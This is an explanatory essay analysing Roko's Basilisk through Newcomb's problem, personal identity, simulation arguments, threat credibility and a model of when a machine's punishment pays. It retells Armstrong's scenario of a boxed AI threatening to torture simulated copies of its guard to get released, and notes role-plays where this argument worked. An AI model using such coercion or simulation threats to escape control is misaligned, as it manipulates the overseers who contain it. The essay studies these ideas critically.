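TDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In Auerbach's version of the Basilisk, complying means taking both boxes, which he called "making the two-box deal". LessWrong's page quotes the phrase with "[sic]" after it, presumably because followers of TDT are known for taking one box. Auerbach used his own labels consistently, but anyone who applies the usual meaning of "two-boxing" to the Basilisk will get the advice backwards.

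In Auerbach's version, taking only Box B is the dangerous choice, but Lucia's retelling makes it the safe one, as it is in Newcomb's problem. She writes that somebody who takes both boxes and does not help to create the AI will suffer for all eternity, while somebody who takes only Box B is presumably safe. But Box A contains helping to create the AI, so a person who takes both boxes does help.

One can repair the picture by copying Newcomb's problem exactly, but with losses in place of gains. Box A is clear and contains the work of helping the machine, which is a loss of c. Box B is opaque. A predictor left it empty if it expected you to take both boxes, and put the punishment in it if it expected you to take only Box B. You must take Box B, but you can choose whether to take Box A as well.

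| | Predictor expected both boxes | Predictor expected only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes (comply) | −c | −c − D |
| Take only Box B (refuse) | 0 | −D |

Refusing is now better by c in each column, so it dominates. If the predictor is right with probability s, complying has an expected value of −c − (1 − s)D and refusing has an expected value of −sD. Complying therefore has the higher expected value when (2s − 1)D is greater than c. If D is a thousand times c, this happens when s is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends taking only Box B, while EDT and TDT recommend taking both boxes once the predictor is accurate enough. This is Newcomb's problem, except that taking both boxes now corresponds to one-boxing.

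The repaired version is no longer Roko's scenario, though. In the top right cell, you comply and receive the punishment anyway because the predictor expected you to refuse, whereas Roko's machine is supposed to spare people who helped. The repaired version also needs somebody to have filled Box B before you choose, but the machine does not exist yet. The suggestion that you might be a simulation is partly an attempt to get around this, since the machine would then already exist.

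The repaired version also loses the connection between the threat and the machine's existence, because it leaves out Roko's idea that the help would make the machine exist sooner. If the work in Box A were mowing lawns, every number in the table would stay the same.

### The machine as the chooser

The comparison works better with the roles reversed. The version below is a reconstruction that extends LessWrong's account of the argument.

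LessWrong's page describes an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows the program exactly, so she can work out before Bob exists how he will behave. If she is certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave the money. A Bob who followed TDT or UDT could recognise that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his program in her head. His decision and her expectation of it would then be correlated without either causing the other.

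Alice has the role of Newcomb's predictor, and Bob has the role of the person facing the boxes. Alice forms a prediction, acts on it, and is beyond Bob's influence by the time he chooses. The correspondence with the Basilisk is as follows.

| Newcomb's problem | The Basilisk with the roles reversed |
|---|---|
| The predictor | The person alive today |
| The person choosing between the boxes | The future machine |
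| Putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Complying, because one expects the punishment |
| The $1,000 in the clear box | The resources that the machine saves by not punishing |
| One-boxing | Carrying out the punishment |
| Two-boxing | Not carrying it out |

Let G be the value to the machine of people's past help, and k the value it loses by punishing those who refused. Suppose for now that people comply if they expect punishment and refuse if they don't, and that the machine always has the same number of refusers to punish.

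| | People expected punishment | People did not expect punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine punishes refusers | G − k | −k |
| Machine does not punish | G | 0 |

These are Newcomb's payoffs with a constant subtracted. If you take $1,000 off every figure in the original table, one-boxing pays $999,000 or −$1,000, and two-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing. Here G replaces the $1,000,000 and k replaces the $1,000.

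The machine's choice has the conflict that was missing from yours. People in the past have already helped or not, so not punishing is better by k in each column, and CDT recommends it. But if people's expectations about the machine are right with probability s, a machine that punishes gets sG − k on average, and one that doesn't gets (1 − s)G. Punishing does better if (2s − 1)G is greater than k. If people's predictions really depended on how the machine reasons, a logical decision theory might recommend punishing for the same reason it recommends leaving the $1,000 behind.

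With the roles reversed, the machine also has an outcome equivalent to leaving with $1,001,000. In a 2014 comment quoted on LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky pointed out that a blackmailing AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment without it having to use any resources to carry it out. This is the bottom left cell, where the machine gets all of G and keeps k. If people can predict the machine, they will see through this bluff, just as Newcomb's predictor sees through someone who only intends to look like a one-boxer.

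The reversed version still differs from Newcomb's problem in several ways. One is that it assumes the machine always has somebody to punish. If Alice is the only person who might help, the machine has to punish only when she has refused, and by then it knows that the threat has failed. It is in the position of Auerbach's player after the alien has opened Box B and shown that it is empty. Punishing Alice would be like still leaving the $1,000 behind, which is much harder to defend than one-boxing while the box is closed. Roko's scenario avoids this extreme case because it involves many potential donors, so the machine could owe its early start to those who gave and still have others to punish.

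The reversal also makes the less intelligent party the predictor. In the usual story, the predictor is a being with an excellent record of predicting people. Here it is a human who has never observed the machine and doesn't have its program. Alice has exact knowledge of Bob in LessWrong's story, but a real person who imagines a vengeful computer can only guess what it might do, and the guess may have no connection with how any actual machine reasons.

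Finally, Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the outcome. Alice loses c if she complies, and she can refuse even if she expects punishment. If she would refuse anyway, the machine would never get G and would only lose k by punishing her. The table leaves out this possibility because it is based on the assumption that people who expect punishment comply. The Basilisk involves two decisions rather than the one in Newcomb's problem, and what each party should do may depend on how the other would respond.

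Alice's stake in the outcome also limits the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In the example on LessWrong's page, both players get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, so each would rather they both cooperated. Yudkowsky's comment treats not carrying out the punishment as the machine's equivalent of defecting. The machine would then cooperate by carrying out the punishment, and Alice would cooperate by complying. But Alice loses c if she complies with a machine that punishes refusers, and loses nothing if she refuses a machine that doesn't, so she would rather they both defected. An argument that rational agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't automatically show that one of them should give in to the other's threat.

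### What the boxes explain and what they leave out

Auerbach was right that Newcomb's problem helps explain how anyone could have taken Roko's idea seriously. Roko relied on prediction to link the future machine to the present. A reader who doesn't know Newcomb's problem will probably miss that link and dismiss the Basilisk at once, on the grounds that a future machine cannot affect the present. That reader may still be right to dismiss it.

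Auerbach also wrote that the problem "isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you", meaning that a machine would have a reason to blackmail you only if blackmail would get you to help. The boxes make this easier to see because Newcomb's predictor also responds to the kind of chooser you are. But someone can accept TDT without being the kind of person who gives in. According to LessWrong's page, which makes the same distinction, a decision theory can allow an agent to carry out acausal threats and promises without leaving that agent open to blackmail.

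The boxes are least helpful for showing what you could do. Besides helping the machine or doing nothing, you could work to prevent it, or help to build a different machine that would not punish anyone. Auerbach's two boxes leave out this last option, even though Roko recommended it.

They also include only one possible machine. A different superintelligence might object to the Basilisk and punish the people who helped to create it. Adding such a machine, with the same punishment D, gives the table a third column.

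| | The Basilisk will exist | No punishing machine will exist | A machine that punishes the Basilisk's helpers will exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −c | −c | −c − D |
| Refuse | −D | 0 | 0 |

Complying no longer guarantees that you lose only c. To decide whether complying is worth losing c, you would need some idea of how likely the Basilisk is compared with the machine that opposes it, and the two-box story doesn't include that information.

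Even with the Basilisk alone, the top row assumes that you know what counts as complying. In Auerbach's version you have to devote your life to the machine, and in Roko's you have to give away all your disposable income. Someone who gave away half might still be punished.

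## How a later machine is supposed to reach a person alive today

In the tables of complying and refusing, D is a loss to the person who refuses. But the machine might not exist until long after that person has died, and it cannot hurt the dead. Anyone who takes the threat seriously has to explain whom the machine would hurt, and why that should matter to someone deciding now. There are four usual explanations, and retellings often switch between them. Most involve a simulation, which here means a computer model of a mind that is detailed enough to think and feel.

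| Who suffers | What this assumes | What you stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| You, still alive or revived | You live until the machine exists, or it can restore your body and brain | D |
| A simulated copy that counts as you | The machine can rebuild your mind accurately, and having your mind is enough to be you | D |
| A simulated copy that counts as somebody else | The machine can make a conscious copy, and you care what happens to it | Some fraction of D |
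| You, because you are already in a simulation | The machine exists now, and people in its simulations cannot tell that they are simulated | D, if you are one of them |

### What Roko's post used

The central passage, as LessWrong's wiki page reproduces it, does not mention copies and reads most naturally as a threat to the donors themselves, who have either survived or come back to life.

Elsewhere in the post, according to RationalWiki, the machine punishes simulations of these people, so Roko's argument seems to have relied on punishing copies as well as the donors themselves. He did not argue that his readers might already be inside a simulation. Stuart Armstrong had made that argument about a different threat five months earlier, and Auerbach's article applied it to the Basilisk in 2014.

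Other retellings treat copying as a kind of revival. In the version on West Coast Stat Views, a perfect copy of your mind "would essentially be you", so making one amounts to bringing you back to life. This claim about personal identity is disputed.

### Whether a copy would be you

The claim rests on the view that a person is a pattern of information in the brain, which could in principle run elsewhere, as a program can move to another computer with all its data. RationalWiki describes this much as a fairly ordinary consequence of thinking that minds are physical. It attributes a stronger view to Yudkowsky, that another instance of you would be you, rather than a twin who starts to diverge from you at once, because nothing marks out either instance as the original. It traces this view to the Extropians, a mailing list where people discussed duplicated minds in the 1990s.

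The opposing view is that a copy is another person, however similar. Readers argued about this beneath *The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about superintelligences that simulate people. One of them cared about his future self because "I will one day become him", and found it much harder to care about a version of himself whose experiences he would never have. Carson McNeil, who was doing a PhD in neuroscience, thought that the future self was an approximate copy too, which happened to run in the same body. He added that experience almost certainly stops in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetic, so an unbroken stream of it cannot be what connects you to tomorrow. (Another reader denied that sleep had ever felt like a blank.)

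The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through cases like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in your body and then destroys your body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers your life and carries on with your plans, so you might think of this as travel. In another case, a newer scanner doesn't destroy your body but damages your heart. You have a few days to live, and you can talk to your replica on Mars. This replica is just like the earlier one, yet it is now hard to believe that he is you.

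In Parfit's other main case, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your memories and character. They cannot both be you, since there are two of them. But if only one of the transplants had worked, you would have survived, and Parfit could not see how a second success would amount to death. He concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and traits that come from yours, even if that person is not identical to you. He thought any cause of the connection would do, reliable or not. On this view, having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit admitted that he might never fully lose his contrary intuitions.

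If that is right, pointing out that a copy is not identical to you does not help much. Suppose the machine copies you as you were when you decided to refuse. The copy's future and your own would both continue from you as you were then, and Parfit's argument gives you a reason to be concerned about both. The copy would go on to have experiences you never have, which RationalWiki lists as a difficulty, but the same is true of you next year compared with you today.

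On Parfit's view, the quality of the copy matters a great deal. Psychological connections come in degrees, and he thought it could be rational to care less about a future self who is only weakly connected to you. You would therefore have less reason to care about a copy with your opinions and a few of your memories than about an exact one. Philosophers who hold that a person is a particular living body or brain reject the whole argument, because to them even a perfect replica is a new person who seems to remember your life.

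### How much of D is left

A threat to torture a copy of you could move you even if the copy is not you, since people pay ransoms for others. RationalWiki therefore goes too far when it concludes that the Basilisk would be meaningless in that case, on the grounds that you would not feel the copy's pain and the machine would have no reason to inflict any. The same article quotes an example by Mitchell Porter, in which a distant AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a man named Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. Porter wanted to show how odd the whole arrangement is, but the threat could matter to Tom even though he would not be the one tortured.

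Let w be the weight you give to the copy's suffering compared with your own. The loss is then wD instead of D, and complying has the higher expected value only if

p > c/(wD).

With the earlier figures of $10,000 for c and $10,000,000 for D, the threshold rises quickly as w falls.

| Weight w | Loss wD | Complying does better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | $1,000,000 | 1% |
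| 0.01 | $100,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | $10,000 | 100%, so never |

A machine could offset a low w by punishing more copies. A thousand copies at w = 0.001 would restore the original figure, if you think suffering adds up across copies. But someone who would comply out of concern for their own copies also has to consider other people's. Helping to create the machine makes it more likely that other people who refused, or copies of them, will suffer, so the same concern is also a reason not to help.

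### Whether you might already be in the simulation

Armstrong's argument does not depend on whether a person cares about copies of himself. He imagined a superintelligence kept in a box, where it can only compute and talk. As *The Hour I First Believed* retells the story, the AI tells its guard that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The guard answers that he does not care about copies of himself. The AI then explains that it started the simulations five minutes ago and that every copy is hearing this conversation, and it asks how likely he is to be the real guard. A commenter on Bensinger's post had heard of at least one role-play of this situation in which the person playing the AI used a similar argument and got out.

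The arithmetic is simple. If there are N simulations and one original, and you give each of the N + 1 possibilities the same probability, the chance that you are the original is 1/(N + 1). The chance that you are simulated is

N/(N + 1).

The probability of being a simulation is 50% with one simulation, 90% with nine, and 99.9999% with the guard's million. The guard can think of the simulated guards as a million strangers and still be unsure whether he is one of them, so the argument does not require a copy of you to be you.

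The formula holds only if several other things are true. The simulations must be running, and you must know how many there are. They must be conscious, or you could rule out being one because you have experiences. Your experience must not reveal whether you are one. You also need a reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely.

The philosopher Adam Elga defended equal probabilities in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when people on Earth send him a message. They have made a duplicate of him, in surroundings indistinguishable from his own, and will torture the duplicate if it does not surrender. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, which gives him a strong reason to surrender. Brian Weatherson replied in 2005 that having no reason to favour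 either possibility is different from having a reason to think them equally probable.

Even if Elga is right, Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists. The guard has only the AI's word for it, and a reader of the Basilisk argument has not had a message at all. Let q be the probability that somebody is running N simulations of you. On one natural way of combining the two uncertainties, the chance that you are simulated is

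q × N/(N + 1),

which is always less than q. If q is one in a thousand, nine simulations make the chance 0.09%, and a million still leave it just under 0.1%.

A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, favours possibilities that contain more people in your position. It gives qN/(qN + 1) instead. With q at one in a thousand and a million simulations, that is 99.9%. Nick Bostrom pointed out that a rule of this kind would make someone almost certain, before doing any astronomy, that the universe contains vastly more people than a rival theory implies. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, though the rule has serious defenders. An argument that relies on N/(N + 1) alone leaves out both this dispute and the question of q.

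Auerbach needed the simulation so that the machine, like Newcomb's predictor, could already be there with its boxes when you choose. Refusing could then cause the punishment without affecting the past.

But a simulated person who complies cannot help to create the machine, because it already exists. In Armstrong's story, the original guard is still alive and can open the box. By the time the Basilisk simulates anybody, the original has either helped or not, so a simulated donation is useful to the machine only through its connection with what the original did or expected.

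Simulating a person to predict their choice also doesn't require punishing them. The machine could stop the simulation once the simulated person decides. To punish that person, it would have to keep the simulation running, which would take more computation. So the chance of being simulated is not the same as the chance of being punished for refusing. If a machine ran nine simulations of a person, stopped eight at the decision and punished only the ninth, the chance of being simulated would be 90%, but the chance of being the one punished would be 10%.

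### Whether the machine could rebuild you

Armstrong's AI deals with a guard who is alive and talking to it. A machine in the distant future would have to rebuild someone whose brain had decayed long before. RationalWiki objects that this would take an enormous amount of data that no longer existed, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. Many different brains could have left behind the same emails, photographs and bank statements. Strictly speaking, information may never be destroyed, but much of it leaves the Earth as heat and light, which no later machine could catch up with.

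People who think the threat survives this objection suggest that the machine could search the internet for signs that somebody had considered the Basilisk and refused. If it couldn't reconstruct that person, it could use whatever data it had about people of the period to simulate an average human mind thinking the same thoughts, or it could simulate a class of minds that might have been in the same position. RationalWiki reports that some LessWrong users took the possibility of such a search seriously enough to look for ways to erase the evidence of themselves.

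Records would certainly be enough to show that a living person had refused, so the difficulty of copying people doesn't protect someone who is still alive when the machine arrives. Records would be much less useful for copying the dead. A large collection of letters might let a machine imitate how you wrote, but most of what you remember never got into a letter. By Parfit's standard, the copy would be connected to you by some opinions and habits, and the machine would have invented the rest. You might reasonably care about the copy a little more than about a stranger.

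Classes of similar minds help even less, because the one who suffers may be a typical reader of the Basilisk argument rather than you, and the machine could simulate such a reader whatever you decided. If other people's refusals are enough to bring about the punishment, your compliance would not prevent it, and you would lose c for nothing. RationalWiki's advice to worried readers raises a related difficulty, which is that a simulation too crude to show that you would ignore the threat is probably too crude to count as you.

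The lost information matters less if the worry is that you are already simulated. A simulated person could not check whether their memories were invented, so having vivid memories does not prove that you are an original. But a machine that invents people is no longer reproducing anyone's choice. The threat was supposed to work by influencing real people in the past, who could infer very little about the consequences of refusing from how the machine treated invented people.

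Accurate reconstruction would also make the case for punishing anyone over the machine's delay much weaker. The machine wants an earlier start because it could then have prevented more deaths. But if it can rebuild a refuser well enough for the copy to be that person, then, as RationalWiki points out, it should also be able to rebuild the people it was too late to save. Their deaths would no longer be permanent, though the machine would still have reason to regret what they suffered before they died.

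## Whether the machine would carry out the threat

Even if the machine could reach you, either because you had lived to see it or because it could copy you accurately, it would still need a reason to hurt you. According to LessWrong's wiki page, commenters in 2010 objected that it would have none. By the time the machine exists, people have already either helped to create it or not, so torturing those who didn't would use resources without making it exist any sooner.

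That settles the matter if the machine follows causal decision theory. Roko had in mind a machine that doesn't.

### Threats that are costly to carry out

Economists and philosophers studied this difficulty long before Roko. Suppose a supermarket warns that it will sell at a loss if a rival opens in the same town. The warning may keep the rival away. But if the rival opens anyway, a price war would cost the supermarket more than sharing the customers, so it has a reason to back down. A rival who works this out in advance will ignore the threat, which is not credible because there is no good reason to expect the supermarket to carry it out.

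Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, examined this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His main remedy was for threateners to bind themselves beforehand. The supermarket could sign a contract to pay a large penalty if it fails to cut its prices, or leave the decision to a manager who enjoys a fight. If it has branches in twenty towns, it might also fight one ruinous price war to show rivals in the other nineteen what to expect. These measures can deter a rival only if it learns of them before deciding whether to open.

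The Basilisk cannot commit itself to anything before it exists, although Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted" to punish. A commitment made on its first day would come too late to influence people who had made up their minds years earlier. It also has no later threats of this kind to make credible, since nobody will have to decide a second time whether to help create it. A reputation for ruthlessness might be useful in its later dealings, but Roko's singleton has no rivals and could presumably control living people without torturing anyone for past choices.

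The machine's builders could make the commitment for it by programming it to punish refusers and announcing this in advance. The threat might well be credible then, but it would be an ordinary threat from living people, whom others could argue with or arrest. Roko's argument is supposed to work without anyone programming or announcing the punishment.

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating after an attack would kill huge numbers of innocent people for no benefit. Kavka thought it could be right to form the intention, because doing so would probably prevent the attack, but wrong to act on it.

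Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. If you intend to at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning and you are free to change your mind, so you will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. Kavka concluded that if you know this, you cannot form the intention.

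In the Basilisk's case, people's help corresponds to the million dollars, and punishing refusers corresponds to drinking the toxin. The machine benefits if people expect the punishment, but by the time it can punish anyone, they have already helped or refused.

David Gauthier, another philosopher, thought it was rational to drink the toxin, because drinking is part of a plan that leaves you much better off than you would have been without it. But in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he concluded that it is not rational to carry out a threat that has failed. Someone who gets what they want by making a promise can keep it and still be better off than if they had never made it, whereas carrying out a threat that the victim has ignored only makes the threatener's position worse. On Gauthier's view, if the machine had threatened one person and that person refused, it should not carry out the threat.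 His test is harder to apply if the machine threatened thousands of people and some of them helped.

### Cooperation without contact

Logical decision theorists question the plain objection because they reject a similar argument about the prisoner's dilemma. On LessWrong's page, the dilemma has these payoffs.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 each | Nothing for you, $15 for the other player |
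| You defect | $15 for you, nothing for the other player | $1 each |

You get more by defecting whatever the other player does: $15 instead of $10 if they cooperate, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. So two followers of CDT both defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

CDT still recommends defecting against an exact copy of yourself, as with the psychological twins, even though the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like an enormous mirror, but he feels flesh when he touches it. The universe is symmetrical, and a double on the other side makes every movement he makes. He is delighted, because he seems to have twice the power he had thought.

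The other player may not have to be an exact copy. Oesterheld describes the view that you should cooperate with anyone similar enough to you, because doing so makes it more likely that they will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. It doesn't require contact, and Oesterheld applies it to civilisations elsewhere in the multiverse.

Yudkowsky designed TDT partly to recommend cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. According to LessWrong's page, both players must follow TDT, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

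Many philosophers are unconvinced by theories of this kind. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by an academic who had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that the theory is wrong and explains why it has had little success in academic philosophy. If such critics are right, the plain objection to the Basilisk is probably enough. But someone who thinks you should cooperate with your copy needs a further reason to believe that the machine would not punish anyone.

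### Alice and Bob

Roko noticed that if agents can cooperate across time without contact, they might also be able to threaten each other that way. In LessWrong's example, Alice knows the program of Bob, a later agent who will treat her well or badly depending on whether she left him money.

If Bob follows CDT, the threat fails before he exists. He would see that Alice had already made her decision and would not use resources to reward or punish her for it. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he can reason differently.

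1. Alice predicted what I would do by working through my code.
2. Whatever I now decide about punishing her, she will have found the same decision in the code.
3. If my code punishes people who leave nothing, she will have expected that and may have left me the money.
4. If my code doesn't punish them, she will have known that she could safely keep it.
5. Code that punishes may therefore get more money than code that doesn't.

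Evidential decision theory (EDT) would not usually lead Bob to the same conclusion. Before he knew what Alice had done, learning that he was the kind of person who would punish her would be good news, because it would suggest that she had paid. But Bob can check his bank balance. Once he knows that she left nothing, he would learn nothing more about the money by punishing her, and he would lose something by doing it. Followers of EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason when the boxes are transparent.

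To carry out the threat, the machine would need to have followed an unusual decision theory, such as TDT, from the beginning, or to have adopted one for some reason other than its causal benefits. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that causal and evidential decision-makers would choose to imitate a timeless one in a large class of problems if they could, which might suggest that a very intelligent machine would end up following something like TDT whatever theory it started with. But a follower of CDT makes such a change only for the sake of its later effects. If other agents were going to examine the machine's code tomorrow, it would have a reason to become an agent that keeps its promises and perhaps carries out its threats. It would have no reason to start punishing people for what they did a century ago, because rewriting its code today cannot change what they expected then.

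People also can't read the Basilisk's code as Alice reads Bob's. According to LessWrong's page, carrying out this kind of blackmail requires a great deal of shared information and trust, which people and the Basilisk don't seem to have.

### When a policy of punishing pays

How well people would have to predict the machine depends on what it could gain from them. The simple model below is original to this report.

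- V is what the machine gains if a person complies.
- k is what it costs the machine to punish a person who refuses.
- r is the chance that somebody who expects punishment complies. People who don't expect punishment refuse.
- a is the chance that a person expects punishment when the machine is one that would punish.
- b is the chance that a person expects punishment when the machine is one that would not.

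V is the value of one person's help, which may be small even if an earlier start is worth a great deal. If a million people together bring the machine into existence a year sooner, V is on average a millionth of what that year is worth to it.

Take a machine that punishes refusers. A person expects punishment with probability a and then complies with probability r, so the chance of compliance is ar. Otherwise the person refuses and the machine pays k. On average, it gets

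arV − k(1 − ar)

from each person. A machine that doesn't punish still gets help from people who wrongly expect punishment. It pays nothing and gets

brV.

Punishing does better only if the first amount is greater, which simplifies to

r(a − b)V > k(1 − ar).

The left side is the value of the extra help that the machine gets by being one that punishes. The right side is the cost of punishing the people who refuse anyway. (If people always refuse, r is zero and punishing never pays.)

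Suppose a person's help is worth 1,000 to the machine (V = 1,000) and punishing someone lowers its payoff by 1 (k = 1). Half of all people expect punishment from a machine that would punish (a = 0.5), and a tenth of those who expect it comply (r = 0.1). Then 5% of people comply and the machine punishes the other 95%, which lowers its payoff by an average of 0.95 per person. Whether punishing is worthwhile depends on b.

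| b | Value of the extra help | Cost of punishing | Does punishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | No |
| 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.95 | No |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.95 | Barely |
| 0 | 50 | 0.95 | Yes |

The two sides are equal when a − b is 0.0095. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if people are about one percentage point more likely to expect punishment from a machine that would carry it out than from one that wouldn't, even though the machine gains a thousand times as much from help as it loses by punishing.

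One percentage point isn't much, however. If the machine gained a million times as much from help as it lost by punishing, the necessary difference would fall to about one in 100,000. The machine might therefore have a reason to punish even if people predicted it only slightly better than by guessing, so showing that they predict it badly is not enough to rule out the threat.

### Why the machine would rather bluff

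In the 2014 comment quoted on LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky acknowledged that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also challenge the plain objection. But he saw another obstacle, since the machine would rather have people believe in the punishment than carry it out.

A machine benefits from a high b, the chance that people expect a punishment it won't have to carry out. If a and b are both 0.9, a machine that punishes gets as much help as one that doesn't, but also spends resources on punishing. If someone is certain of punishment for refusing, regardless of what the machine is really like, then punishing them gains the machine nothing, whether or not they comply.

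Roko thought people who took his argument seriously were more likely to be targets, and some readers have worried that their own fear puts them in danger. But fear alone would not give the machine a reason to hurt them. Their fear would also have to depend on what the machine would really do, so that they would be less likely to feel afraid if it were going to leave them alone.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a similar problem, because each would like to defect while the other expects cooperation. Yudkowsky said that they would need to know each other very well to rule this out, even if both were trying hard to cooperate. As far as he could tell, nobody, including himself, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed by a future machine even if they tried, and he asked why anybody would try.

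In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for anxious newcomers to LessWrong, Raemon (2023) defended this explanation. He wrote that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as simulating it, and that he would want at least a planet-sized brain and a lot of time to think about philosophy before making a specific, conditional deal with one. One commenter agreed that such threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what superintelligences might do to each other, since they could have the knowledge that humans lack.

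Another reader asked why the machine couldn't reason that torture would slightly raise the chance of cooperation, which might be worthwhile if its own existence were at stake. With the figures above, about one extra helper per thousand people would indeed make it worthwhile to punish the other 950 or so. But the extra helper must be someone who would not have helped a machine that was bluffing. People who help because they believe in the punishment would often have believed in it anyway, so the machine can't count their help as a benefit of carrying it out.

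Yudkowsky did not offer a proof. He said there were other obstacles but would not describe them in case his reasoning had a flaw, so nobody else can judge how strong they are. The argument he gave depends on how closely people's expectations follow what the machine would do.

### Whether a rough idea of the machine is enough

Some LessWrong users have since questioned whether a person needs detailed knowledge of the machine. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves, but can be fairly confident that it won't usually give up its queen for a pawn. Similarly, most of what goes on in a superintelligence may be irrelevant to whether it punishes refusers. If a short argument settles that question, a person might be able to follow it while understanding almost nothing else about the machine.

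This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, which it could do without a perfect simulation. If the machine and the person used the same reasoning to decide whether punishing was rational, they would tend to get the same answer, like two calculators doing the same sum. Then a would be greater than b.

But somebody would have to show that the short argument determines what the machine does. The machine could go through the same argument, see why it frightens people, and conclude that they would be frightened whether or not it punished anyone. Defenders of the threat reply that a person who reasoned correctly would have foreseen this too, so an empty threat would not have frightened them. That is true of Alice, who can check Bob's code, but it is much less clear that it applies to people who have only read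 about the Basilisk. None of them could examine the machine, and they have come to opposite conclusions from roughly the same arguments. Their beliefs probably depend more on their temperament and on which replies they have read than on what the machine will decide, and in that case a and b would be almost equal.

Nobody has measured the difference between a and b, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The difference might be negative: if people who worry about a punishing machine take more care to build one that doesn't punish, belief in the punishment will be more common when the machine turns out to be harmless. Even someone who thinks V is enormous would need a reason to expect the difference to be positive, and the mere possibility of a tiny positive difference isn't one.

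In the question *is acausal extortion possible*, a newcomer to LessWrong proposed a simpler blackmailer than a superintelligence. The poster accepted that humans lack the computing power to model a superintelligence accurately, and that a superintelligence would therefore have no incentive to do anything but bluff. The poster then imagined an alien that controls a superintelligence and uses it to watch a simulation of you. The alien realises that you have thought of this possibility and decides to torture many copies of you unless you do what it wants. You might be able to model the alien, because its mind is no more complicated than yours.

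One commenter replied that aliens are no easier to predict, because we know nothing about them, and that even humans are too varied for this to work. The poster mostly agreed and added that you would have to model the alien modelling you, with a certain accuracy, as well as what the alien was seeing.

Another commenter asked how it could be blackmail if you didn't know what the alien wanted. The poster answered that it might want anything. One alien might want you to order chocolate ice cream because of some remote effect on the future, while another wanted you to order vanilla. Whichever you ordered, one of them would punish you. But this gives neither alien much motive to do so. If their threats cancel out, you are no more likely to order chocolate than if nobody had threatened you, so the alien that wants chocolate gains nothing by torturing copies of people who order vanilla. The Basilisk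 makes a more definite demand, that people help create it, so this objection is weaker against Roko's version.

### Whether a benevolent machine would torture anyone

So far, k has included only the machine's resources. A benevolent machine would also count the victim's suffering as a loss. If it sets that loss at 10,000 for each person punished, k rises from 1 to 10,001. Even if nobody ever expected punishment from a machine that would spare them, the extra help would be worth only 50 per person, against a loss of about 9,501 from the punishments.

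RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "a Friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it exist has probability ~0". He added that if he had expected a particular design to do this, he would have built a different AI.

Roko had conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but he thought it was utilitarian. In the example above, punishing becomes worthwhile if V is more than about 190,000. A machine that could have saved 150,000 lives a day by existing sooner might well value a major donor's help at more than that. A large enough benefit to other people could outweigh the victims' suffering, however heavily the machine counts it.

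RationalWiki points out that Yudkowsky has defended this kind of arithmetic himself, arguing that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let a large enough number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Anyone who agrees cannot reject the Basilisk merely because it tortures people. RationalWiki contrasts this view with Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the suffering of one child, and notes that most readers do not conclude that Omelas is the utopia they want.

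Utilitarianism alone does not lead to Roko's conclusion, though. Once the machine exists, torturing a refuser adds suffering and saves nobody, so a utilitarian machine that judged the act by its causal effects would not do it. It would punish only if it also followed a decision theory that counted the benefits of people having expected punishment, and if those expectations depended on its decision.

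Roko was also writing about a machine that follows CEV, which need not be utilitarian. Such a machine would punish someone only if people, were they better informed, would want it to torture some of them for the benefit of the rest.

A benevolent machine could get help without frightening anyone, too. The model assumes that people who don't expect punishment never help, but SIAI had donors before Roko wrote his post. Let h be the chance that such a person helps willingly. The value of the extra help is then

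(a − b)(r − h)V.

If 10% of people would help a machine out of fear and 12% would help one they trusted, r − h is negative. A machine whose cruelty people could foresee would then get less help than a kind one, even if nobody rose up against it as Gerard describes.

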